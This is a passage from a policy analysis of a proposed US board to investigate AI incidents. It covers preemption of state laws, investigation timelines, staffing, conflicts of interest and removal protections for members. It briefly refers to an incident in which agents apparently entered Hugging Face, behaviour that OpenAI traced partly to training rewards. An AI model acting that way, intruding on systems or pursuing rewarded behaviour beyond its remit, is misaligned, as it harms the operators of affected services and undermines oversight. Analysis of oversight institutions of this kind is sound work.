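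The disagreement affects review boards as well as reporting deadlines. Suppose Illinois later created its own board and required developers to respond to its recommendations. A company could argue that this was a new incident-reporting obligation, which the original FRONTIER Act would forbid. If federal law only set a minimum, Illinois would have a much better chance of keeping the board.

A federal minimum standard can still lead to lawsuits, because a state law may be stronger in some respects and weaker in others. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, but California also sends its Legislature an annual summary and protects some whistleblowers. A court that judged California's whole law weaker because of its deadline could strike down its other provisions too. Congress should require courts to compare the laws provision by provision, and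 should expressly protect reports to state legislatures.

The November elections made this dispute more pressing. Democrats will have 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues, and states may act before Congress does. Developers therefore have more reason to seek a federal limit on what states can require, and Democrats in Congress have more state laws to protect.

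### Would the findings arrive too late?

A full investigation can take a year or more, but developers replace their leading models within months. If a board took as long to reach a final vote on the Hugging Face attack as the NTSB did on the Washington collision, it would vote in July 2027. By then, OpenAI would probably have changed its models, its test environments and some of the staff involved, so a recommendation about one setting in an old system could be useless.

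Organisational causes of an incident outlast the model involved, because replacing the model doesn't change who can stop a test or whether that person hears about an alert from another team. The board's most useful recommendations might concern these arrangements, and they could apply to several generations of models.

The board can also issue urgent recommendations before its investigation ends, as the NTSB did after the Washington collision. Congress could require a factual report within 60 days, urgent recommendations whenever investigators find a continuing danger, and a final report within six months. If the board missed the six-month deadline, it could publish the facts it had established and say which questions remained open.

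A board could meet deadlines only with enough staff. If a full review occupied six investigators for eight months, a board with 40 investigators could complete about ten a year. Mitiga's co-founder counted roughly 30 disclosed accounts of incidents between July and October, so the board would have to choose carefully which incidents to review in full and ask developers for short reports on the rest. A board that promised to review everything would soon have a backlog, like those at the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board.

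### Who would do the investigating?

An AI board could have the same conflicts of interest as the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Washington Times (2024) reported on a proposal to give that board subpoena power. Some of its members still worked full-time in the private sector and could have obtained a competitor's secrets through subpoenas. Even investigators who had left the industry might hope to return to it or have friends on the team under review.

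A board staffed only by people with no industry experience might not know which records to ask for. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. METR and Redwood did find important evidence at OpenAI, but only with help from OpenAI's own models.

Full-time government employment would reduce the conflict, because federal law makes it a crime for government employees to take part in matters that affect their financial interests. A board could also require new investigators to sell their shares in AI companies and keep them off cases about a former employer for several years. This would make recruitment harder, since some candidates would have to give up large holdings. Congress could authorize pay above the normal federal scale, as it does for the SEC.

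Temporary appointments could supply rarer skills. The BRIDGE AI Act, another of the Republican bills from 18 November, would create a pilot programme for CISA to recruit specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories. A specialist on loan from a developer could explain how a type of training works, while permanent staff decided what caused the incident.

Markey's board would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts, Johnson reports. These specialists could reconstruct how agents entered Hugging Face. The board would also need people who can interpret training records, because OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to rewards during training. And because the decision to let the test continue was a management failure, it would need people who know how organisations handle warnings.

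### Could a president dismiss the members?

Five-year terms give the members less protection from removal than they seem to. In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), the Supreme Court let the president remove a federal attorney before his four-year term ended. Congress can protect members more by listing the permitted reasons for removal. The NTSB's statute lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance.

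The Supreme Court upheld a similar clause for FTC commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it interpreted that decision narrowly, as an exception for multi-member expert bodies that do not wield substantial executive power. *Trump v. Slaughter* then put the 1935 decision in doubt. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, in March 2025 without citing any of the reasons the statute allows. That September, the Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case. At oral argument in December, most justices seemed to favour the president.

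Unlike the FTC, Markey's board would not write rules or sue companies, so its supporters could argue that a decision against the FTC's protection doesn't settle whether a board that only investigates can be protected. Opponents could reply that issuing subpoenas is a serious use of executive power, but congressional committees also issue subpoenas, which weakens that reply.

Sponsors shouldn't rely on winning this argument, because a president may dismiss a member before the courts rule. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman, who then sued. Markey also wrote to the president in May 2026 about another board, asking why he had dismissed every member of the National Science Board, which governs a federal research agency (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2026).

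Congress can make dismissals of board members less damaging even if it can't prevent them. It could let career staff continue an investigation when the board has too few members to vote, require them to preserve the evidence, and have them send their factual report directly to Congress after a fixed period. A president who dismissed the members could still delay the official finding of cause but would find it harder to hide the facts.

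A more unusual option is to put the board in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president cannot dismiss the GAO's head, who serves a single 15-year term. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that officials appointed by Congress may investigate but may not enforce the law, which suits a board that only investigates and recommends. But the board would depend on congressional leaders for its appointments and budget, so an inquiry into a company with powerful allies in Congress could still meet political resistance.
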